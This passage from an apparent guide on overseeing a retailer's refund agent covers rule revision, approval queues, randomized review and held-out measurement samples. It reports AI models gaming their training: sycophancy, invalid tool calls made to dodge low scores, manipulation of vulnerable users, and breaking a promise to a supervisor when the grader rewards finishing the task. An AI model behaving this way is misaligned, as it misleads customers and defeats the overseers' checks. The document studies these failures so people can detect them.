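Wrongful grants are harder to repair. Asking an honest customer to return $40 that the agent paid by mistake may not be worth the time and lost goodwill. The retailer may reasonably let customers keep such payments and fix only the cause, but it should still count them as errors.

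### Correcting the rule

A wrong decision may come from the agent's instructions, a rule check or the policy. Zha and colleagues describe how the logistics company revises the rules for its agent, which audits damaged parcels. A program compares the agent's answers with the auditors' verdicts, groups the errors by cause and labels each cause as a missing rule, a wrong rule or a conflict between rules. Five or more similar errors trigger a revision, which usually changes one or two rules. The developers then test the revision on past cases to make sure it doesn't break decisions that were right before.

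A version of this process run by a language model cost $5 to $10 per cycle, compared with about 70 hours of experts' time. The more important question is whether the new rules work on new cases. This table compares the agent's accuracy with that of a program that approves everything:

| Cases | Agent's rules | Approving everything |
|---|---|---|
| 993 used to refine the rules | 79.6% | 74.6% |
| 1,462 held out | 77.3% | 76.6% |
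| 894 from a recent week | 76.8% | 74.6% |

The agent beat blanket approval by 5 points on the cases used to refine the rules, but by only 0.7 on the held-out cases. Using the rules, it did catch some claims that auditors rejected, which blanket approval never does. But anyone who looked only at the first row would have overestimated how much the revisions helped. The retailer should likewise test a corrected rule on decisions that weren't used to write it.

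### Narrowing what the agent may do

If the cause isn't clear or will take weeks to correct, the retailer can take some decisions away from the agent. June's results might justify sending all damage claims to staff while the agent continues to handle lost parcels.

Jarmak recommends treating each kind of action separately, because success at one reveals little about another. Hundreds of clean restarts of a service don't show that an agent can safely replace the service's passwords. An agent should gain freedom one step at a time, and that freedom should be reconsidered when its model or instructions change, because the old record describes a different system. Some irreversible actions should always need a person's approval, however good the record is. If an error is rare and severe, the operator may never see enough cases to justify removing that approval.

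The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed use similar restrictions. Some agents can read a company's systems but can only write a report for an engineer. Others work in a sandbox, an isolated copy where rule-based checks run before any change reaches the real system.

The operator should test that a restriction works. Jarmak built a queue to hold certain actions until a person approved them, but an audit found that some scripts skipped the queue when a required component was missing. The retailer can test its approval step in a copy of the system by rejecting one refund, requesting another with the approval service switched off, and checking that neither goes through.

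### Testing whether review improves decisions

Having a person approve each action is expensive and may not help. If an operator sends the riskiest actions to review, it can't tell whether review helps by comparing reviewed actions with unreviewed ones, because the reviewed group would contain more failures even if the reviewers did good work.

In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by choosing at random which actions to review. They used retail tasks with simulated customers. Whenever the agent proposed a tool call, such as cancelling an order, the system either ran it immediately or sent it to a reviewer, with equal probability. The reviewer was a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, which could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. Each agent completed 2,280 conversations.

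The benefit of review depended on the action. For an agent running on GPT-5 nano, reviewing order cancellations and item changes made success more likely, but the result for payment changes was inconclusive. For an agent running on Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing calls that only read data had almost no effect on average, although reviewing account lookups helped.

In a second experiment, on a simulated phone, reviewing all calls about time and calculations raised the GPT-5 nano agent's score by 1.8 points (95 percent interval −0.2 to 3.8). Reviewing only the calls that built a timestamp raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). Timestamp calls are a promising place to concentrate review, but the result needs confirmation because the experiment covered 49 overlapping groups of calls. Even if review did nothing, two or three of those groups would be expected to show an effect by chance.

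Sawarni and colleagues tested small agents with a model as reviewer and no real customers, so their results don't show how much human approval would help a refund agent. But the retailer could copy the design by sending a random half of the agent's proposed high-value grants to staff before payment. Other reviewers, who don't know which cases staff saw, would then judge the final decisions in both groups. The comparison has to include proposals that staff turned into refusals, because some of those refusals may be wrong. If staff approval cut the error rate from 6 to 3 percent, the retailer would need about 750 reviewed cases in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

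### When the agent learns from the evidence

Training the agent on reversals, complaints and reviewers' verdicts can make these signals less reliable. The same is true of early signals such as angry replies.

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes the ratings and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited this behaviour.

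OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it based on the other results and began withdrawing it within days. The trial was a poor test because it measured user approval, the same kind of evidence used in training, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in it.

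Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on real users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes two ways in which the agent exploited this process. The training system originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that edits were becoming rarer and changed the scoring.

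A refund agent could exploit similar gaps. If the retailer trained it on reviewers' verdicts and dropped every "cannot tell", the agent might learn to leave out the facts that a reviewer needs. If handing a claim to staff carried no penalty, it might hand over every difficult one. The retailer should track how often reviewers answer "cannot tell" and how often the agent hands claims to staff, as well as the error rate.

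Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder for an agent to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users object when the agent fails them. This is plausible when a programmer is waiting for code. It doesn't apply when the agent wrongly grants a customer's request or flatters a user who enjoys it, because neither has a reason to object.

An agent may also treat some users worse than others. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated users' ratings. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. At that rate, a random sample of 250 users would include only about five vulnerable users.

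### Models that follow their grader

Training can teach an agent something more general than a few tricks. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The model may learn to do the task well, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards. These are hard to tell apart because they produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

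Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

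| Version of the model | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version looked honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a good score on an honesty test wouldn't have revealed how it behaved otherwise. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in preferences about coding style, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, though the evidence was mixed on some of them. The effect was specific to the grader. Conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed the models' behaviour much less over training.

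The experiment used research versions of o3 rather than the one OpenAI released, and the beliefs were artificial, so it doesn't show that an ordinary refund agent would behave this way. But it gives the retailer a reason to distrust a model judge's verdicts on an agent trained with the same judge.

### Keeping a review sample out of training

The best protection is a random sample of decisions that the retailer uses only for measurement. The retailer should draw the sample after the agent has acted, so that nothing in a case reveals whether people will review it. It should not use the verdicts to train models, write the agent's instructions or choose the model judge. Developers can instead learn from flagged decisions, appeals and a separate set of reviews.

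If the retailer kept half of its 1,000 reviews for measurement, the margin of error on the overall rate would grow from 1.41 to about 2 percentage points. If reviewers find wrongful refusals in the reserved half, the retailer must still pay those customers. If they find a serious fault in the agent, the retailer should correct it, stop using those cases for measurement and draw new ones to judge the corrected agent.

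Comparing the reserved sample with the evidence used in training shows whether that evidence still indicates which decisions were correct. Suppose the retailer trains its agent to avoid reversals, and they fall from 1,400 to 700 a month. If 10.6 percent of refusals in the reserved sample are still wrong, the agent has probably learned to discourage appeals rather than make fewer errors, perhaps by wording refusals so that an appeal seems pointless.

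The reserved sample can become misleading too, if developers use it to choose between versions of the agent. Suppose they try 20 versions, each with a true error rate of 4.5 percent, and score each on 1,000 randomly chosen reviews. If the versions' scores vary independently, the best version will have a measured error rate of about 3.3 percent by luck alone. The retailer should therefore choose a version with one set of reviews and measure its error rate with another.

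A reserved sample also can't reveal errors that its reviewers can't see. If the agent has learned from other reviews to write persuasive files, those files will persuade these reviewers too. The retailer needs evidence the agent can't influence, such as the carrier's own investigation.

Even an accurate result applies only to the conditions in which the agent worked. An agent that decides correctly because a check rewards it may behave differently when the retailer removes that check, so the retailer should draw a new sample of decisions whenever it changes how it monitors or trains the agent.
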